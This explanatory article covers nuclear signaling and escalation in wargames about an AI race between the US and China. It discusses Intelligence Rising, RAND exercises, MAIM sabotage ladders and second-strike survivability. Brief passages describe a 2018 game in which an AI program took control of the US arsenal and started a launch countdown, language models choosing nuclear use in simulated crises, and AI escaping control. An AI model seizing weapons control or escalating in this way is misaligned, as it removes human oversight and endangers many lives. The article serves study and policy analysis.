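# Nuclear signaling and the nuclear threshold in wargames about AI leads

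## AI leads, nuclear signals and how a wargame works

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for the actors in a simulated conflict and then face the consequences. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built wargames about the race to advanced AI, in which players often represent the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of one such game, Intelligence Rising, with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers taking part. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home of the world's most advanced chip plants, and the simulated world was close to a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

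TIME's account mentions no nuclear alert or threat from either team. Any influence nuclear weapons had on the players came from knowing that both countries had them. This influence is called the nuclear shadow, which is the effect a possible nuclear war has on decisions before anyone has used a nuclear weapon.

### What an AI lead is

An AI lead is an advantage that one state, or its companies, has over rivals in the most capable AI systems. The lead may be only a few months, but players treat it as decisive, partly because it might compound. The big AI companies want systems that can do AI research, and the first state to have one could use it to build better AI, widening its lead until the rival could not catch up. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary between games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and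 colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, prefer the term "radically transformative AI", which they define by how much it changes society, using farming and the steam engine as comparisons.

The other reason is military. TIME reports that the winner of the race might gain a way to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal. One way would be to disable nuclear command and control, the warning, communication and decision systems that direct nuclear forces. A state that lost those systems might lose its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) give the fear of retaliation much of the credit for keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, and ask whether AGI will end that deterrence. A state that expects to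 fall behind for good may also consider a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks down this argument claim by claim.

Whether a lead would work this way is far from settled. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), experts consider whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mostly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. Perry World House (2026) adds that militaries benefit from a technology when they work it into training, doctrine and routine, which they do slowly. On this view, a country could have the best models in the world for a year and gain very little from them in a war.

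In a wargame, though, what the players believe matters more than who is right. *Infinite Potential*, an account of an exercise by the American research institute RAND, describes participants arguing over whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. Their answers shaped how seriously they took moves that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China less stable. Designers can also settle such questions in advance through the rules. TIME notes that the rules of Intelligence Rising assume that very powerful AI will come within a few years and will probably be dangerous. If a game's rules make an AI lead decisive, players can be expected to act accordingly.

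### Three ways to send a nuclear signal

Nuclear signaling is a state's use of alerts, force movements, threats or statements of doctrine to tell a rival that nuclear use is possible.

**Alerts and force movements.** The United States grades the readiness of its forces by defense readiness condition (DEFCON), from 5 in ordinary peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. In October 1973, the United States put its forces at DEFCON 3 to warn the Soviet Union against sending troops to the Middle East. The government does not normally announce the current level, so rivals have to infer it from visible movements, such as bombers dispersing to other airfields or submarines leaving port.

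An alert tires crews, delays maintenance and puts more weapons on the move, which raises the chance of an accident. These burdens are a large part of why a rival takes an alert more seriously than a speech. But a state preparing to attack would do many of the same things. In 1983 NATO rehearsed its procedures for nuclear release in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces raised their own readiness in response. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

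Militaries try to prevent this by announcing their drills. US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, began its yearly exercise Global Thunder on October 22, 2026. IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s* (2026) describes the use of bombers and airborne command posts. The command said the exercise was regular and not a response to world events or any other state. Russia's state broadcaster gave Russian readers the same assurance in Vesti.ru's *Американские военные приступили к стратегическим учениям ядерной триады*. Announcing drills lowers the risk of a false alarm but makes the opposite mistake a little easier, since a rival used to routine drills may mistake a real warning for another drill.

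Nuclear activity in a wargame is sometimes unintended. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes a 2018 crisis game, unconnected with any AI race, in which a software crash gave an AI program control of the American arsenal and the program started a launch countdown. The American players asked one another how to signal that it was an error. A specialist canceled the launches by hand with about five seconds left. The Chinese, Russian and NATO teams learned of it only at the debrief.

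**Explicit threats** take almost no effort to make, but a leader who threatens and then backs down may find the next threat ignored, and a leader who wants to avoid that may feel bound to go further than planned. Speakers therefore tend to stay vague, which makes it easier for others to take a threat too seriously or not seriously enough. When Vladimir Putin said in September 2022 that he was not bluffing about using every means to defend Russia, other governments had to guess how much of it he meant. Players in a wargame have to make the same kind of guess with less information, because they may have met the person making the threat only that morning.

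**Statements of doctrine.** A state can also say in advance when it would use nuclear weapons. The best-known case is China's policy of no first use, a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. China has made this promise since its first test in 1964. The foreign ministry's wording, quoted in CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026), rules out first use "at any time and under any circumstances". Beijing repeated the commitment in a November 2025 white paper on arms control; the text in China Daily presents it as a form of transparency about intentions. Early in 2026 the Chinese ambassador Shen Jian called on the nuclear powers to conclude a treaty on mutual no first use, and added that if the United States doubted such promises, the parties could negotiate a legally binding text (*Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*).

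American officials doubt China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Liang reported in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026) that US intelligence alleges China has put intercontinental missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases. Filling silos is consistent with the promise, since a state that plans only to retaliate also wants missiles that survive a first strike. But nobody can verify a promise about the future, so whether people see the missiles as preparation for a first strike or insurance against one depends on whether they trust Beijing. China can also send nuclear signals without breaking the promise. In *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, the Federation of American Scientists expects Chinese nuclear forces to raise their readiness in a crisis, under procedures that Beijing described in 2008. A player who puts China's missiles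 on alert is therefore acting within Chinese doctrine, however the American team interprets the move.

The United States has never made such a promise. Its 2018 and 2022 nuclear posture reviews left open the option of using nuclear weapons first, in extreme circumstances, to respond to a non-nuclear strategic attack on the country or its allies. The 2018 review gave attacks on nuclear command and control as an example, so an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems could conceivably qualify.

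This policy was still in place in the autumn of 2026, while the plans under it were being reviewed. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told a conference in August that he had no change to announce and that the Pentagon would not publish the review, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that the review will recommend more limited nuclear options, short of an all-out attack. The review was still under way in early October, when IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026) cited analysts who feared that such options would make escalation more likely. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, instead expects that more launchers in a region would make an adversary slower to consider nuclear use there.

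A state can easily publish a nuclear doctrine, but it gives up some freedom of action if it intends to follow it. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that public nuclear doctrine systematically overstates willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if the rival believes the threat. A player who prepares by reading official documents may therefore start the game more hawkish than the officials who wrote them.

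### Signaling, tactical use and strategic use

Everything described so far falls short of the nuclear threshold, the point at which a non-nuclear conflict escalates to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Beyond it, tactical use means limited use against military targets in a theater of war, and strategic use means large attacks on a rival's homeland. Tactical weapons usually have shorter ranges and smaller yields, but the weapons don't always fit these categories. The US Navy's low-yield W76-2 warhead flies on the same submarine-launched missile as its strategic warheads, so an officer watching a radar screen could not tell which was coming.

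Accounts of wargames often blur these categories. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising record their games on a form with a single theme for "military actions or threats", which could cover anything from a naval blockade to a nuclear ultimatum. Press reports also blurred the categories when they called language models bloodthirsty after Kenneth Payne of King's College London set the models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie give the figures separately: nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games, tactical use in 95 percent, and strategic threats in 76 percent. The last figure counts threats, not the number of cities destroyed. Payne's design helps separate signals from actions because each model first signaled its intentions in public and then chose an action, which could be quite different (Payne 2026, *Shall we play a game?*).

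### How the games work

Panda and Reddie divide wargames into those meant to teach and those meant to answer a question. Many of the AI race games are tabletop exercises, which are short, discussion-based wargames led by a facilitator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built theirs mainly to teach. Their game still provides some evidence, but they did not design it to measure how often people resort to nuclear weapons.

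In an **open-ended role-play**, players act as governments, companies or even the AI, and may try anything they can think of. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with a dozen people, whose roles included a US president and a chief of staff. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The great strength of this format is that a player can order a nuclear alert that no designer foresaw. Its drawback is that no two sessions give players the same choice, so sessions can't be compared reliably.

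In a **one-sided cabinet exercise**, all participants play officials in the same government. In RAND's Day After AGI series, they act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and recommend a response to a crisis over frontier AI. Their arguments can be very good evidence of how advisers reason. But no team plays China, so the exercise doesn't test whether an opponent would panic or do nothing if the US raised its alert level.

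Some designers instead write the opponent's moves in advance. Every group that plays against this **scripted rival** faces the same provocation at the same moment, so differences between groups come from the players. However, the players' signals cannot frighten or reassure the rival. If a team signals and the rival escalates anyway, that is not evidence of how a real opponent would respond.

A **randomized experiment** randomly assigns groups to scenarios that differ in a single fact. Half the groups might read that the rival's AI can track their missile submarines, and the other half that it cannot. With enough groups, random assignment evens out the other differences between the halves, which isolates the effect of that fact. This requires many players, and senior officials are scarce. Participants are therefore more often students or members of the public, and the scenario has to be short.

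All but the simplest games need an adjudicator, a person or team that decides the results of the players' moves. Large wargames have a dedicated "white cell" for this, while in tabletop exercises the facilitator often does it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they adjudicate slightly differently from one another, for example in how they resolve the nationalization of a company. This discretion matters more with nuclear moves. The adjudicator may have to decide whether the rival notices an alert, whether a cyberattack blinds its early-warning system, and how many missiles survive a first strike. A ruling that none survive would greatly change the rest of the game.

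For these reasons, one game is one observation. Suppose that every game of a certain type has the same chance *p* of ending in nuclear use. The chance of seeing no nuclear use in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a single game without nuclear use is compatible with any *p* up to 95 percent, so it rules out almost nothing. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* draws on a US–China game that its organizers ran 15 times. Even if none of 15 games ended in nuclear use, *p* could still be as high as about 18 percent.

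Even a precise estimate would describe the game rather than the real world. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, point out that wargames are usually run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, and that they give players a strong bias toward action. People who give up their free time to play want something to happen. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so there is no real record to correct the results against. Panda and Reddie conclude that the value of a game played once or twice lies largely in learning how and why the players made their decisions, and so in the debrief afterward.

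Two questions follow for games about AI leads. The first is whether the risk of nuclear war restrained the players, by making them afraid to push a nuclear-armed rival too far, or intensified the competition, by making the loss of an AI lead look like the loss of the nuclear deterrent. The second is whether the answer depends on the player pool, the kinds of people or models that play the game. Fear of retaliation may hold some players back. Others may feel what scholars call the nuclear taboo, a moral norm against using nuclear weapons at all, but there is no reason to assume that generals, students and language models feel it equally, or that language models feel anything.

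## Why an AI lead might bring nuclear weapons into a crisis

The theory behind these games is mostly older than AI. Writers on international relations have seen uneven growth as a cause of war since Thucydides, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A rising state can try to avert a preventive attack by promising to be generous later, but its rivals have little reason to believe the promise, because nobody will be strong enough to enforce it by then.

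An AI lead could make this old problem worse. Changes in industry and population take decades to shift the balance between two states, but an AI lead might shift it in months. AI capability is also harder to measure than missile silos, which governments can count by satellite, and Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to disagree about who is ahead. Two governments could then go to war, each convinced it had a good chance of winning.

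### The trailing state runs out of time

A trailing state's intelligence service might report that the rival is six months from an AI that can do AI research unaided. The trailing state's leaders may conclude that once the rival has this AI, they will never catch up. They may also conclude that they will soon be unable to stop the rival at all, since every month it gains more data centers, better security and better AI to help with that security. They would then have reason to act soon, if they are ever going to act.

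A state that trails in AI might turn to nuclear weapons because they may be the one kind of power in which it has not fallen behind. Its economy cannot catch up in six months, but its old warheads, if they reached their targets, would do as much damage to a country with AGI as to one without it. Its leaders might raise the alert level and demand that the rival stop training, or they might attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr gives this as a reason to doubt that anyone would try, but it also means that conventional weapons would not be enough for leaders who had decided to stop a large, scattered project by force.

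Mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, is supposed to deter both sides from attacking. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that it fails when leaders see the loss of sovereignty as worse than their own destruction, even if they know that nuclear war is possible. The open-ended games can show whether players in second place do attack.

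Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that arrive with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated play is a little surprising, since players who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by punishing cheats. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions once Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or AI that does not do what its makers want. As in any such model, the results depend on the assumed payoffs.

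The length of the dangerous period also matters, and two contributors to the Perry World House and RAND volume disagree about it. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst time is a long, uncertain stretch before AGI arrives, when each government guesses at what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it pushes companies and states to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, because a fast race run in secret would leave the trailing state just as uncertain, with less time to think.

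### When a gamble looks worth taking

A simple inequality captures the trailing state's choice. It acts if

s × p × D > q × N + c

Here s is the chance that the act stops the rival, p is the chance that the rival's lead would otherwise bring domination, and D is the loss from being dominated. Multiplied together, they give the loss that the state can expect to avoid. On the other side, q is the added chance of nuclear war, N is the loss from such a war, and c covers all other costs, such as sanctions or a conventional war. Solving for q gives the highest added risk of nuclear war that the state would accept:

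q = (s × p × D − c) / N

Suppose s = 0.5, p = 0.4, D = 60, N = 100 and c = 2. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. The left side of the inequality is 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 = 12. Subtracting c leaves 10, and dividing by N gives a break-even q of 0.10. The state acts if it estimates the added risk of nuclear war at less than 10 percent.

| What changes | Expected loss avoided | Break-even q |
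|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0.10 |
| The act is half as likely to work (s = 0.25) | 6 | 0.04 |
| Domination is as bad as nuclear war (D = 100) | 20 | 0.18 |
| The lead is unlikely to bring domination (p = 0.1) | 3 | 0.01 |

Much of the debate about AI and nuclear war is about the values of these variables. Mazarr thinks s is small, and the Lowy Institute article is about governments for which D is larger than N. The political scientist James Fearon, whose chapter in the Perry World House and RAND volume is discussed below, thinks p is small. If p were 0.1, the state would accept hardly any added risk of nuclear war, and if p were below about 0.07, the act's other drawbacks would outweigh its benefits even if it added no risk of nuclear war.

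John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. No row in the table would justify a risk that high. But Kennedy was guessing, as a leader in an AI crisis would be. Nobody in a situation room can tell 4 percent from 18 percent, so a small change in mood could change the decision.

The inequality also compares acting now only with doing nothing, though a government can spy, copy, negotiate or wait a month for better intelligence. It assumes the leading state won't respond, but that state could guard its data centers, which lowers s, or share some of the benefits of its AI, which lowers D. And because q is only the *added* risk, leaders who believe that nuclear war is coming anyway may put q close to zero and be more willing to act.

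The calculation also has no term for an AI that escapes everyone's control, a danger that Rendall and colleagues add to the familiar ones of defeat and war. Suppose the trailing state sees a 10 percent chance that the rival's project produces such an AI, separate from the chance of domination, and fears this outcome as much as nuclear war. Stopping the project is then worth another 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, and the break-even q rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Fear of the technology itself can make an attack more attractive, even to a government that doesn't expect the rival to abuse its lead.

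The same inequality applies to threats, with different numbers. A threat usually carries less risk of nuclear war than an attack, but it is also less likely to work because the rival may not believe it. The inequality does not account for anger, exhaustion or the nuclear taboo, and a leader who rejects nuclear use on principle would never make the calculation. These limits are a good reason to run wargames, where researchers can observe what people do.

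### Would the missiles and submarines survive?

A trailing state with a secure second-strike capability has much less to fear from a rival's AI lead. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence rests on this capability. She and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who had made their case in Foreign Affairs in 2025, conclude that AI cannot give a state complete dominance while its rivals keep that capability.

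AI might take away a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, and mobile missiles survive by moving before anyone can aim at them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a "transparent ocean", in which AI picks out submarines from faint signals across many sensors, and similar tracking of mobile launchers. Better missile defenses could then shoot down whatever survived the first strike, even if those defenses couldn't stop a full attack.

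A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to stop every warhead. Suppose the trailing state has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying any given launcher. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Now add a defense that stops 80 percent of the warheads that the survivors launch. Each of the original 100 warheads then has a 1 percent chance of arriving. The chance that none arrives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker would still more likely than not lose a city.

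That calculation assumes each launcher survives or is destroyed independently. A cyberattack on nuclear command and control could make this assumption false, since one hidden flaw might keep every launcher from getting its orders. Rodriguez, summarizing the interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, identifies cyber operations as the most likely weak point, because physics and countermeasures limit what better targeting can do. IAPS counters that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off any outside network, which would make a disabling cyberattack very difficult even for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks). Controlled games have tested how players react to such weaknesses.

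Fearon adds that the defender has many cheap countermeasures, such as building decoys, moving its forces at random or developing other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker cannot test a disarming first strike against a real adversary, so its leaders would have to risk the country's survival on a simulation. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

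AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposite view, arguing that a disarming strike was always physically possible but too expensive. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker and gives up. But if AI and automated factories cut the price of an interceptor to $1 million, the richer side could afford to keep up, leaving the trailing state more vulnerable. This is a fair objection to treating the limits as laws of nature, though cheap interceptors would not solve the problem Fearon raises, that nobody can rehearse the strike.

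The main problem may be time, because a weapon that takes decades to build could be out of date before it enters service. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the field would have advanced by a century's worth of ordinary research by 2040. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years past the level once expected for the end of that boat's life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast.

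*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, makes the same point with a historical counterfactual. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike first, and Soviet leaders would have been tempted to strike before they did. In fact, each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to protect itself. IAPS expects that an AI takeoff lasting months or years would also give China time to notice and respond, but allows that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could take it by surprise. Even if China noticed early, it would not have enough time if it had to respond by building a new class of submarine.

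Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the Perry World House and RAND volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, the fear that a rival is about to carry one out could provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified worries could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Doubt about whether missiles would survive an attack is perhaps the most direct path from an AI lead to a nuclear alert, because it requires no wish to threaten anyone. Leaders with such doubts can scatter the launchers, send more submarines to sea, and prepare to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land. They might also automate part of the launch decision. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and suspect that automation would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The other side could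 mistake any of these precautions for preparations to attack.

### From sabotage to nuclear forces

AI could cause a nuclear crisis without threatening any state's second strike if one state attacked another's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of such attacks can be a source of stability. They describe a regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that seeks sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its project. They believe the superpowers are more or less in this position already, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

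Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of escalation starts with espionage. The next steps are covert sabotage, for instance by an insider who tampers with training data, and then open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. Higher up, a government might bomb the data center, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The last step is a wider conflict, in which states threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. They hope that states will avoid escalating far if they all know what the steps are. To make this more likely, they want governments to explain the ladder to each other in advance and build their data centers away from cities.

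A crisis could escalate faster than the ladder suggests. If malware shuts down a power plant, the victim may not know at first whether the target was an AI company or the air base on the same grid, and it may not know who did it. Mueller points out that sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations can all stay covert, which weakens any promise to retaliate. A government that can't identify the culprit might let the attack go, or it might blame the obvious suspect and put its forces on alert.

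Within months, three RAND researchers replied to Hendrycks and colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr later restated the main objections. He argues that the threat is not credible because a conventional attack could not succeed. He adds that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The threat might also encourage states to move faster, in his view, since a state that reached superintelligence quickly could use it to block the strike. He also considers the doctrine profoundly destabilizing.

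*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, responds to the charge from Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". It argues that these threats are self-defense, because the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to keep some balance of power. That may be right ethically, but it doesn't help much with the missing threshold. A government has to decide at some point that its rival's latest training run is a bid for dominance and last year's was not. If the two sides draw this line in different places, they will disagree about whether an act of sabotage was self-defense or an unprovoked attack.

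The argument became much more concrete in the late summer of 2026, when Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Stokes wants the US government to work out beforehand what it would do if China came close to winning the race, including how and when it might intervene, though he does not assume that China will win. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centers. He also recommends running scenario exercises on this decision, so more wargames may well address the question.

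Stokes warns that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French report on the paper. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, thinks strikes should not be an option. He calls it reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers over what a data center might do in the future.

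The prominent Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, responded to the think-tank paper on AI in little more than a week. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), Hu wants China to treat such a strike as a declaration of war and to retaliate against American bases and data centers in Asia and even targets in the United States. He also urged China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he described as its final card in a military confrontation. Hu said he aimed to deter war, not start one. He does not speak for the government, and he did not promise a nuclear response to a conventional strike.

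Data centers have already been bombed in a real war, when Iran hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran has no nuclear weapons and the facilities were in third countries, so the attack is weak evidence of what would follow a strike on Chinese or American soil.

### What would hold leaders back

If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right about second strikes, a state that loses the AI race may become poorer and less influential than its rival. But it would not have to accept an invasion or an ultimatum, because it could still destroy the rival's cities. Both p and D in the inequality then fall, which weakens the reason to gamble. This holds only if the trailing state's leaders trust their own arsenal, which is why the arguments about submarines matter so much.

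A nuclear threat over a data center is also hard to believe. To carry it out, a government would have to accept the likely loss of its own cities just to delay a rival's AI program. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory, described how a government can pressure a rival without promising to start a nuclear war. It can take steps that make the situation harder to control, such as moving missiles, and leave the rival to worry about accidents. An alert can therefore influence a rival that wouldn't believe an explicit threat. A wargame that only lets players choose whether to launch leaves out these steps, which are the moves a trailing state would most plausibly make.

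Slow adoption by the leader's military would also make a lead less frightening. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed by Pruet and colleagues, compared a force that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Stokes agrees that AGI would not bring dominance by itself, since a state has to convert it into economic, military and political strength. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even if AGI produced a wonder weapon, such as a fully disarming cyberattack, a powerful state would have trouble turning its military strength into the political results it wanted.

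If a military is slow to adopt AI, everyone has time to think, and the trailing state has time to steal or copy the technology. But the delay might not calm the trailing state. Its leaders may see that their rival's AI improves every year but its army has yet to use it, and decide to act before it does.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), since published by RAND, proposes a strategy that tries to strengthen these restraints without winning the AI race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as the expected gains from a first strike fell. In the worked example, a more resilient industry lowers s, and halving s cuts the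 risk that a trailing state would accept from 10 percent to 4 percent.

The hardest objection to this approach is probably the one in the forum post about the 1950s. To withstand a rival's advances, a state must keep pace with them, and Cold War governments managed this because weapons improved slowly. The trailing state also has a reason to attack the data centers this year if it can see that they will be well protected by next year. Frelinger and Mueller could fairly answer that a race has the same problem and fewer safeguards.

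### The Soviet hints of 1969

No state has yet attacked a rival over an AI lead, but governments have considered preventive attacks on a rival's nuclear program. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered striking China's program in the early 1960s. American officials decided against it, partly because an attack would only have delayed the Chinese bomb.

Five years after China's first nuclear test, Soviet leaders considered the same thing. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, even though China had only a few dozen nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had many thousands. When the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, tried to telephone Beijing later that month, the Chinese operator refused to put him through.

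The Soviet government then began to hint that it might attack China's nuclear sites. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if it did. American officials told reporters about such approaches. The Chinese government seems to have discounted the danger until late August, when the Americans began to take it seriously in public. In September a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB wrote in a London newspaper that a strike was possible. Kosygin and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport that month, and China agreed to hold border talks.

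The nuclear hints brought China into talks, but they also led to a nuclear alert after diplomacy had begun to work. Chinese leaders came to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October most of them left Beijing, and the military dispersed its forces and put its small nuclear missile force on alert. The Soviet delegation arrived, no attack came, and the crisis faded.

The Soviet Union may never have intended to strike. If it did, the risk of even a few Chinese warheads surviving and the prospect of a long war with a country of 800 million people would both have been reasons to stop. Historians cannot easily separate these motives. Unlike in the worked example, the stronger state threatened the one that was catching up. This makes 1969 a closer match for Stokes's scenario, in which an American government considers bombing Chinese data centers to protect its lead. China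 could then hit little beyond the Soviet Far East, but today it has hundreds of warheads and missiles that can reach the United States.

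## Open-ended games of the AI race

In an open-ended wargame, where players may try anything the facilitator allows, a team losing the AI race can carry out the kind of attack the Soviet Union only hinted at in 1969. The best documented of these games, Intelligence Rising, began in 2017 as an unstructured role-play among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, who gave it written rules in 2019.

### How Intelligence Rising works

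The players form four teams. Two represent governments, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. Every team commits to its moves before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out all the results at the same time.

Each turn, a team divides its research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which AI advances lead to which others, with radically transformative AI at the top. The team also gets two "policy actions", which can be anything from a visa program for AI researchers to a naval blockade. A government that uses one action on a nuclear alert has only one left for everything else it wants to do in that two-year turn. Teams can keep their research and policy actions secret, and the facilitator then resolves them in private.

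The facilitator tracks each team's hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget, and uses these numbers to judge whether an action succeeds. Nuclear forces have no separate number. Global stability is scored on a scale up to 10, and is often low before any team is close to winning. It starts at 7 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, mainly because nobody has dealt with the harms of new AI products or because the United States and China have acted against each other.

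A team that reaches the top of the technology tree can deploy its system, and a roll of the dice determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending for everyone. If two systems each have a 70 percent chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is only 49 percent. This gives a government a reason to stop a careless rival. When American companies raced each other and neglected safety, Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed attacks with this motive, more often by China. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

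### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

The evidence comes from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours in all. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the games. They also helped design the game and wrote the paper about it with Alexander Saeri, who ran none of the games but led the sessions in which the others pooled their recollections. The three facilitators had filled in documentation forms for only 17 games and had also written client reports for about a quarter of the games. Otherwise they relied on memory, in some cases of games played almost four years earlier.

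Each facilitator listed recurring storylines, and the three then sorted their points into groups on a virtual board. This is a reasonable way to find out what experienced facilitators noticed repeatedly, but a poor way to measure how often something happened, and the results are given in phrases such as "in most games" and "quite a few games".

In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching radically transformative AI, a recurring storyline labeled "bad losers". The attacker was usually a bloc of a government and its national companies. Players on the Chinese government and company teams tended to sit and plan together, although nobody had told them to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a cyber operation in which China and Tencent try to halt Alphabet's project or steal the technology. An "attack" by the runner-up could therefore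 be anything from hacking to open war, and most of these attacks may have been far below the nuclear threshold.

The facilitators believe the runner-up felt justified. Without a treaty protecting its independence, a state could see its rival's deployment as a threat to its existence, and a player who reasons this way is making the argument for preventive attack. After running the games, the facilitators were much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also came to think that a good ending often requires an agreement that both democratic and non-democratic governments will keep their autonomy, but they admit they don't know how to make the winner honor it.

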